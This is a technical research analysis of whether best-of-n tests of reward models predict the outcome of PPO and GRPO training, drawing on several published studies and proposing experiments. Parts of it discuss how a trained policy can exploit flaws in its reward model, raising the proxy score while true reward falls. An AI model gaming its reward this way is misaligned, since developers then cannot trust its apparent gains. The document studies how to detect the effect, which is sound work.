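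This can quickly reverse a result. Suppose 99% of a policy's responses have true rewards with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model scores them perfectly. The remaining 1% have a true reward of −3, but the reward model scores them all 10. The last column of the table shows the ideal solution of the objective that PPO and GRPO share, with a KL coefficient of 2.

| | Best-of-4 | Best-of-16 | Best-of-64 | KL-penalised optimum |
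|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of flawed responses | 4% | 15% | 47% | 57% |
| Change in true reward | +0.90 | +1.09 | −0.16 | −1.46 |
| KL divergence (nats) | at most 0.64 | at most 1.84 | at most 3.17 | 2.00 |

Best-of-16 is much better than the starting policy and the optimum is much worse, although both are at a similar distance from it. Best-of-16 can make a flawed response at most 16 times as likely. The optimum weights responses by the exponential of their scores, so a flawed response with a score of 10 becomes 57 times as likely.

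A second reward model might lack this flaw but be noisy everywhere, with a correlation of 0.5. Best-of-16 gains about 0.9 with the noisy model, so the flawed model scores higher on that test. At 2 nats, the optimum for the noisy model gains about 1.0. Neither a best-of-16 test nor the first steps of a GRPO run would reveal the flaw to the developer, since a small GRPO step with the flawed model still raises the true reward.

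Shang and colleagues prove that reward errors on sufficiently improbable responses hardly affect policy gradient training for a given length of time. But the probability threshold in their proof shrinks exponentially with training time, so the guarantee is most useful for short runs. *GRAM* (2025) reports that, in experiments, PPO exploited learned reward models more than best-of-n did.

A larger $n$ brings the best-of-n test closer to training. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) drew up to 1,024 responses to each of 500 mathematics problems, which takes best-of-n to a KL divergence of about 5.9 nats. Each reward model had to score over 500,000 responses, so the test saves less compute relative to training. It still can't show responses that only a trained policy would write.

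### An experiment that would separate the accounts

Comparing existing reward models can't easily show why best-of-n and training disagree, because the models differ in many ways at once. A cleaner experiment would alter one reward model and use every version with best-of-n, GRPO and PPO. A stronger reward model would serve as the true reward, as in Gao et al.

The experimenters would first standardise the scores for each prompt, using responses from the starting policy, so that every prompt has a mean of 0 and a spread of 1. They would then make four altered versions:

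- **Offsets.** Add a random number to all the scores for each prompt.
- **Spreads.** Multiply each prompt's scores by either 0.2 or 2, chosen at random.
- **Stretched scores.** Replace each score $z$ with $e^z$, then restore the mean of 0 and the spread of 1.
- **Wrong order.** Swap the scores of some responses to the same prompt.

The offsets, spreads and stretched scores all preserve the order within each prompt, so best-of-n would still return the same responses. The wrong order should harm every method, so including it tests whether the experiment can detect harm. The table gives the predictions for training. The percentages compare gains in true reward after small updates with equal KL divergence. They assume the normal model and, for PPO, an accurate value function.

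| Alteration | GRPO, original argument | GRPO, gain formulas | PPO, original argument | PPO, gain formulas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offsets | no change | no change | worse | noisier until the value function learns them |
| Spreads | no change | no change | worse | 23% less gain |
| Stretched scores | no change | 24% less gain | no change | 24% less gain |
| Wrong order | worse | worse | worse | worse |

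Stretching the scores is the decisive test of whether GRPO needs only their order. If it does, its results should stay the same. By the gain formulas, however, the correlation with the true reward is multiplied by $1/\sqrt{e-1}$, or 0.76, and the gain falls with it. The original argument also predicts no change for PPO, because stretching every prompt's scores in the same way keeps them comparable across prompts.

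The 24% loss depends on the original gaps being right. If the reward model exaggerates differences between good responses, compressing the top scores could help. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) does this with a transformation that is roughly linear up to a reference score and flattens above it. In its example, a slight improvement to an already good response makes it ten times as likely relative to the starting policy with the raw scores, but only 1.01 times as likely with the transformed scores. It would therefore be useful to add a compressed version to the experiment.

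Training runs also vary by chance, so each version needs several random seeds. A control based on *InfAlign* (2024) could show the size of this variation. The control replaces each score with the share of the starting policy's responses to the same prompt that score no higher. Strictly increasing changes to a prompt's scores don't affect this share, so the original, offset, spread and stretched versions all become the same reward. Any differences between their runs must then come from chance.

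The PPO runs need separate value pretraining for each version and should record results before and after the value function has learned the offsets. Adding Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, would isolate the effect of that division, since the random spreads should harm Dr. GRPO as much as they harm PPO.

This experiment would show which features of the scores each method uses, but not how much those features vary between the reward models that developers choose from. To measure that variation, a team could put a dozen existing reward models on a common overall scale, then calculate the average of $\rho s$ and the average of $\rho s t$ for each. If the formulas hold, the average of $\rho s$ should predict GRPO results better, and the average of $\rho s t$ should predict PPO results better. The team can calculate both using only the scores and true rewards of the responses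 it has already drawn for a best-of-n test.

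## Comparisons that used the same reward models

Studies that used the same reward models for both best-of-n and PPO show how well one result predicts the other. Malik and colleagues published both scores for each of 17 reward models. In their data, best-of-n scores identified the very bad reward models but predicted PPO scores poorly among the others. The three models with the highest best-of-n scores did worse in PPO than almost all the rest.

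### Seventeen reward models in best-of-16 and PPO

RewardBench 2 contains 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. In five of the areas, a reward model has to score one good response above three bad ones, so random guessing scores 25%. Malik and colleagues tried 113 reward models in best-of-16. The models' benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with their average best-of-16 results on seven tests of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and other skills.

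The responses were generated with Tulu 3 8B SFT, an eight-billion-parameter language model. Malik and colleagues had also tried stronger models, but those models answered correctly so often that it made little difference which response a reward model picked.

They then trained the same language model with PPO separately on each of 17 reward models. Before this training, the language model's average score on nine tests was 54.1. For each reward model, they report the best checkpoint from runs with several settings. The table gives the average scores for four groups of reward models. The two score columns cover different sets of tests, so scores can be compared only within a column.

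| Reward models | Number | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tulu, trained on preference data that include the PPO prompts | 9 | 51.9 | 60.1 |
| The same, but deliberately bad | 3 | 36.8 | 49.5 |
| Built on Tulu, trained only on other preference data | 2 | 49.6 | 57.8 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 55.6 | 55.6 |

The deliberately bad models learned from preferences with reversed labels. The Llama-based models performed best in best-of-16, but PPO with them improved the policy by only 1.5 points on average, compared with 6.0 points with the nine models in the first row.

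Malik and colleagues published best-of-16 and PPO scores but not the correlation between them. The next table gives the ordinary correlation and the rank correlation calculated from those scores. The rank correlation uses only the order of the scores.

| Reward models included | Number | Correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 17 | 0.85 | 0.13 |
| All except the worst one | 16 | 0.18 | −0.04 |
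| All except the three deliberately bad ones | 14 | −0.54 | −0.36 |
| All those built on Tulu | 14 | 0.97 | 0.63 |
| The nine in the first row above | 9 | −0.11 | 0.00 |

The correlation of 0.85 depends almost entirely on one reward model. That model scored 20.8 in best-of-16 and 38.0 in PPO, far below every other model in both. Without it, the correlation falls to 0.18. A developer could have used a best-of-n test to rule out this model, but almost any other test would also have shown that it was poor.

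Among the remaining models, the three based on Llama account for most of the disagreement. Leaving them out raises the rank correlation from 0.13 to 0.63. The negative correlation of −0.54 also comes mainly from these three, so it isn't evidence that better best-of-n results generally lead to worse PPO results.

Among the nine good models that match the policy, best-of-16 scores didn't predict PPO scores, but the PPO scores varied very little, from 59.5 to 60.7. The best-of-16 scores ranged from 48.0 to 53.8, and the model with the lowest score reached 60.2 in PPO. With nine models, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.7 to 0.6, so the data are compatible with a fairly strong relationship in either direction. Reporting the best checkpoint may have narrowed the PPO range, since it hides any later decline caused by a policy exploiting its reward model.

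### Why the Llama-based models did badly in PPO

Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model should share the policy's lineage and be trained on prompts similar to those used in PPO. Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct both descend from the same base model, but different organisations trained them further in different ways. Several of the 17 reward models had the same learning rate and number of training passes, so mismatches in lineage and in prompts can be examined separately. Where a row below covers two reward models, the scores are averages.

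| Built on | Preference data | Number | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | Tulu | 2 | 53.3 | 59.9 |
| Llama | Tulu | 1 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Tulu | Tulu and Skywork | 1 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Llama | Tulu and Skywork | 2 | 56.1 | 55.2 |
| Tulu | Skywork | 1 | 49.2 | 58.5 |

Building the reward model on Llama instead of Tulu, with the same preference data, raised the best-of-16 score by 1.4 and 2.3 points but lowered the PPO score by 3.5 and 5.2 points. This supports Malik and colleagues' view that lineage was involved, although each comparison includes only three reward models.

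The mismatch in prompts, by contrast, lowered scores in both best-of-16 and PPO. The PPO prompts came from the Tulu preference data, and the reward model trained only on Skywork data did worse with both methods than those trained on Tulu data. A developer could therefore have spotted this problem with a best-of-n test. The benchmark would have been misleading, because the Skywork-only model scored 65.8 on it, while the two Tulu-only models scored 60.0 and 58.9.

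The effect of lineage may arise because reward models favour text from their own base model. Malik and colleagues found a slight preference of this kind when they compared how reward models ranked eight language models' answers to 977 prompts. In best-of-16, the Tulu policy writes all the candidates, so the preference has little effect on which one is chosen. PPO, however, could gradually move the policy towards Llama's style without improving its answers. If so, the reward model would be misranking responses that the starting policy rarely writes, and GRPO would have the same problem.

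Another possible explanation, which Malik and colleagues did not test, is poor cross-prompt calibration. The prompt offsets depend partly on the network's starting weights, so replacing Tulu with Llama could produce offsets that are harder for the value function to learn. It could also change the reward spreads so that the wrong prompts have the most influence on PPO's updates. Neither change would affect best-of-16.

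Malik and colleagues repeated the PPO runs for the mismatched models with a KL coefficient of 0.0325 instead of 0.05, and the models still did badly. The lower coefficient makes the reward about 1.5 times as strong relative to the KL penalty, so it would help if the scores were slightly too small overall. It doesn't correct offsets or change the ratio between the spreads of different prompts.

With the three Llama-based models, PPO's best results were only 0.4, 1.7 and 2.3 points above the starting policy. If PPO had first improved the policy and then exploited the reward model, the best checkpoint should have captured some of the early improvement. The small gains could mean that the training signal was poor from the beginning, as it would be with large unlearned offsets, or that exploitation began before the first good checkpoint.

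A simpler difference between the two tests is that the reward models scored responses to the test prompts in best-of-16, but only responses to the training prompts in PPO. The PPO policy then answered the test prompts without a reward model. A reward model could rank responses well on the test prompts but badly on the training prompts. This seems an unlikely explanation for the Llama-based models, which were all trained on the Tulu preference data, but running best-of-16 on the PPO training prompts would be an easy way to check.

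### What a rerun with GRPO would add

Training the same policy with GRPO and the same 17 reward models would help to separate these explanations. GRPO removes differences between prompts in reward offset and scale, so if the Llama-based models did badly again, poor cross-prompt calibration could not be the main reason. Errors in the order of rewards within a prompt, or in the gaps between them, would be more likely, including errors on responses that appear only after the policy has changed.

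If the Llama-based models did well in GRPO, the cause would probably be something that GRPO removes, which could be the offsets, the differences in spread or an inaccurate value function. Two further runs would narrow it down. Dr. GRPO would restore the differences in spread but not the offsets, and PPO with each prompt's mean reward subtracted would remove the offsets but keep the value function.

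The comparison would need a carefully chosen group size and number of responses per update, since GRPO with 16 responses per prompt trains on far more text per step than PPO with one. The runs should also start from the same policy and use the same prompts as before.

A developer could partly answer this question without any training. They could sample several responses to each PPO prompt from the starting policy and compare how much each reward model's offset and spread vary across prompts. If these varied no more for the Llama-based models than for the others, poor calibration would be a much less plausible explanation.

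### Small best-of-n tests can predict PPO

Two other studies found that best-of-n predicts PPO reasonably well. Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the same set of about 105,000 preference pairs, randomly reversing a different share of the labels for each model. They used each model in turn as the true reward and the other nine as imperfect proxies for it, which gave 90 combinations.

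For each combination, they compared two policies that had the same training settings. One, $\pi$, was optimised for the imperfect reward model, and the other, $\pi^*$, for the true reward. If $J$ is a policy's average true reward and $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, the measure of success is

$$\frac{J(\pi) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_0)}$$

A value of 0.75 means that using the imperfect reward model achieved three quarters of the gain available from the true reward. Wen and colleagues calculated this measure for best-of-1280 and for PPO without a KL penalty, on 2,733 prompts.

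In Wen and colleagues' main result, best-of-n seems more predictable than PPO. Accuracy on the response pairs in RewardBench, an older benchmark, had a rank correlation of 0.75 with success in best-of-1280 and 0.61 with success in PPO. They suggest this is because best-of-n is a more local and stable form of optimisation.

The difference disappeared with new responses, five per prompt. The table shows how well several measurements on these responses predicted success. The uncertainties are about 0.02 for the first four rows.

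| Measurement on five responses per prompt | Best-of-1280 | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | 0.656 | 0.671 |
| Rank correlation with the true reward | 0.664 | 0.680 |
| Ordinary correlation with the true reward | 0.663 | 0.685 |
| Result of a best-of-5 test | 0.666 | 0.670 |
| Calibration error of the preference probabilities | 0.173 | 0.063 |

The fourth row comes closest to testing whether best-of-n predicts PPO. The best-of-5 test predicted PPO results as well as it predicted best-of-1280 results. Both correlations were only moderate, so a small best-of-n test can be an imperfect predictor even of a larger one.

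Comparing the second and third rows helps show whether reward gaps matter, because gaps affect the ordinary correlation but not the rank correlation. In the normal model described earlier, the ordinary correlation is $\rho$, which determines the gain from best-of-n and GRPO. It predicted PPO results no better than the rank correlation did. This is weak evidence that gaps are unimportant, because adding label noise to otherwise identical reward models probably damages the order and the gaps together. The two correlations are also nearly the same if the scores are close to normal.

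The calibration error in the last row is the difference between the preference probabilities implied by the gaps and the reward model's actual accuracy. It barely predicted success with either method. It doesn't measure the prompt offsets, so this result can't show whether those offsets harm PPO.

The reward model's training probably kept the offsets small. Wen and colleagues added a regularisation term based on the squared scores to the Bradley-Terry loss. This penalty favours an average score near zero for each prompt, because once the average is zero, adding the same number to all of a prompt's scores raises the loss. PPO may therefore have had less trouble with offsets than it would with a reward model trained on the Bradley-Terry loss alone.

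The 90 combinations also come from only ten reward models and ten PPO policies, so they are far from independent. In a separate test of KL penalties, the rank correlation between accuracy and PPO success was 0.48 without a penalty, compared with 0.61 in the main result, a difference almost as large as the one between PPO and best-of-n. The correlation was 0.67 with a KL coefficient of 0.05 and 0.63 with 0.1, so how well accuracy appears to predict PPO success depends on PPO's settings.

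Kim and colleagues used existing reward models instead of making noisy copies, and tested them on mathematics problems with checkable answers. In their test with up to 1,024 responses per problem, they recorded how the quality of the selected response changed as $n$ grew. Let $f$ be the curve for selection with the true reward and $g$ the curve for selection with a given reward model, both plotted against $x$, the square root of the KL divergence. Their measure of how far the reward model falls short is

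$$\gamma = \frac{\int_0^k |f(x) - g(x)|\,dx}{\int_0^k f(x)\,dx}$$

where $k$ is the largest value of $x$ in the experiment. A perfect reward model has a $\gamma$ of 0. If the area between the curves is 3 and the area under $f$ is 10, $\gamma$ is 0.3.

$\gamma$ is calculated only from best-of-n, so comparing it with PPO results directly tests whether it predicts them. For PPO with a Mistral-based policy and ten reward models, $\gamma$ explained more than 70% of the variation in the trained policies' results, which corresponds to a correlation of at least 0.84 in absolute value. With ten models, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.84 runs from about 0.4 to 0.96.

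This result also makes it less likely that a difference in lineage is always harmful. Kim and colleagues used reward models built on Llama, InternLM, Gemma and Pythia, among others, so most of those used in PPO had a different lineage from the Mistral-based policy. The reward models also had different scales. Some gave each step of a solution a score between 0 and 1 and combined these into a single score, while others gave the whole response one unbounded score. Best-of-n results predicted PPO results well despite these differences.

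Mathematics may be an unusually easy case, though. Answers are right or wrong, and the reward models ranged from a 1.4-billion-parameter general model to specialists in checking solutions, so they probably differed more in quality than Malik and colleagues' nine good models. Any sensible test can predict results more easily when the models differ greatly in quality.

### When the test and the outcome use the same standard

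How closely best-of-n and PPO results agree also depends on the tests used to measure them. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studies preferences that differ between users. Each of its 2,830 prompts comes from a particular user and has two responses, one that follows the user's known preferences and one that avoids them. Human raters gave the first kind an average of 4.84 to 4.93 out of 5 for meeting those preferences, depending on the subject, and the second kind 1.44 to 1.49. Factual accuracy differed much less, averaging 4.94 to 4.99 for the first kind and 4.55 to 4.72 for the second.

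The most accurate reward model picked the preferred response 75.94% of the time in its best subject. The reward models normally saw only the prompt and the response, and adding the user's history made existing reward models less accurate. They could do better than chance because some personal preferences overlap with what most users want.

Ma and colleagues report that their benchmark predicts both best-of-n and PPO results better than earlier benchmarks for personal preferences. They judged the responses by the same kind of personal criteria they used to build the benchmark, so some of this advantage is expected. The result suggests that a benchmark predicts both methods' results better when it measures the quality the developer wants. It doesn't show that a reward model's best-of-n score predicts its PPO score, because a benchmark can correlate with both scores even if they aren't closely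 related to each other.

In Malik and colleagues' data, by contrast, the average for best-of-16 covers seven tests and the average for PPO covers nine. A reward model that is especially good at a skill tested in only one of these sets would appear to work better with that method. This difference is unlikely to explain the large drop for the Llama-based models, but it could easily change the ranking of nine policies whose PPO scores are within 1.2 points of each other.

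### Which comparisons predict each method

Wen and colleagues also looked at which pairs of responses best predict each method's results. They sorted the responses to each prompt by true reward and measured the reward models' accuracy on pairs from different parts of the ranking. For best-of-n, the most informative pairs combined a response from the middle of the ranking with one from lower down. For PPO, the most informative pairs combined a response from near the top with one from the middle.

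Wen and colleagues attribute this to the strength of the optimisation. PPO trains the policy to write better responses, so the reward model then has to tell good responses apart. This explanation fits the concern that a test on the starting policy's typical responses can miss what happens later in training. But it is a little surprising for best-of-1280, which also selects from the extreme top of the scores.

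Kim and colleagues found a difference that suggests another conclusion. They compared two ways of grading a reward model on several correct and incorrect solutions to the same problem. Under the strict grade, the model passes a problem only if it scores every correct solution above every incorrect one. The other grade is the share of correct-incorrect pairs that the model ranks correctly.

Strict grades predicted best-of-n results well but PPO results less well. One of the grading designs most strongly related to $\gamma$ explained 74% of the variation in PPO results, while the best design for PPO explained over 83%. Kim and colleagues conclude that best-of-n benefits from precise ranking, while PPO benefits more from a stable training signal.

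Both grades use only the order of the scores, so the difference between them isn't evidence that PPO needs correct gaps or calibrated offsets. A likely reason for the difference is that one incorrect solution with a very high score can make the reward model fail the strict grade on a problem and also make best-of-n choose the wrong solution. In PPO, that solution is one of many responses that contribute to the update. If this explanation is right, the share of correctly ordered pairs might predict GRPO better than the strict grade does, because GRPO gives an advantage to every response in the group, even though best-of-n is more closely related to the strict grade.

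One area of RewardBench 2, Ties, does test gaps between scores. A prompt might ask for a colour of the rainbow, which has seven correct answers. Part of the Ties score depends on whether the gap between the correct and incorrect answers is larger than the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring correct answers. Ties scores were less closely related to best-of-16 results than scores in most other areas. Malik and colleagues explain that the seven tests don't cover the skill that Ties measures. Another reason could be that best-of-n ignores the gaps. GRPO and PPO both use them, so a useful follow-up would test whether Ties scores predict results with those methods.

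The choice of test prompts also matters more for predicting PPO results than best-of-n results. In Wen and colleagues' study, accuracy on mathematics prompts had a rank correlation of 0.61 with best-of-n success on mathematics, but only 0.15 with PPO success on mathematics. Accuracy on safety prompts predicted PPO success on mathematics better, though still weakly, at 0.31. When they reworded some of the test prompts without changing their meaning, accuracy predicted best-of-n success almost as well as before, but its relationship with PPO success weakened steadily as they reworded more prompts. A test for PPO may therefore need to match the final use more closely than a test for best-of-n, even when both measure the same ranking accuracy.

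### Predicting policies trained with GRPO

None of the four studies above trained policies with GRPO. Hamidieh and colleagues did, and they compared best-of-n with both GRPO and PPO, but used different rewards for the latter two. They applied best-of-n to the starting model as one of the simpler predictions to compare with their own method, which combines already trained policies.

The GRPO experiments used mixtures of rewards calculated by a program, such as vocabulary diversity, formality and readability, while the PPO experiments used mixtures of scores from learned reward models. In both, Hamidieh and colleagues measured how much of the trained policy's gain in reward the prediction reproduced. An error of 0 means the prediction matched the gain exactly, and an error of 1 means it was as far off as the starting model.

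Best-of-n had a median error of about 0.37 over 32 mixtures in GRPO. In PPO, its errors were about 0.24 over eight mixtures of one set of reward models and 0.22 over three mixtures of another. Taken at face value, the higher error in GRPO is the opposite of what the argument from best-of-n to GRPO implies.

However, the comparison is weak evidence against that argument, because the rewards or the training settings may have made the GRPO results harder to predict. Another simple prediction, which uses only the already trained policy with the largest weight in the mixture, also had larger errors for GRPO than for PPO. When Hamidieh and colleagues' method had to estimate the mixture weights, its error was 0.28 for GRPO and 0.05 and 0.07 for the two sets of PPO runs.

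The errors measure how closely best-of-n matches the size of the gain in the reward used for training, but the argument is about whether best-of-n and training rank reward models in the same order by true reward. Best-of-n could reach only 60% of the trained policy's gain with every reward model and still rank the reward models correctly. It could also match every gain in training reward without revealing that one of the policies had learned to exploit its reward model.

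Hamidieh and colleagues' results are more informative about reward spread. The average of several unrelated rewards has a smaller spread than the individual rewards, because low scores on one often offset high scores on another. If four unrelated rewards each have a spread of 1, their average has a spread of 0.5. PPO with a KL penalty keeps this smaller spread, so the policy should move less. GRPO divides by the spread, so the policy should move about as far as it would with a single reward.

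The method's predictions needed a correction for this difference. For the PPO policies, combining the existing policies using the mixture's weights reproduced 78 to 108% of the gain in reward without it. For the GRPO policies, the combined policy was too close to the starting model, especially when the mixture contained many rewards. Hamidieh and colleagues therefore multiplied the combined change by a factor based on how much the existing policies cancelled each other out. The factors were 1.29, 1.63 and 2.00 in examples with two, four and eight rewards.

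This fits the spread-based account of GRPO and PPO, but the PPO experiments tested it only weakly. Hamidieh and colleagues note that the four reward models in the larger PPO set largely agreed, so averaging their scores would have reduced the spread much less than averaging unrelated rewards. Training on the same mixtures with both methods would give a clearer comparison.
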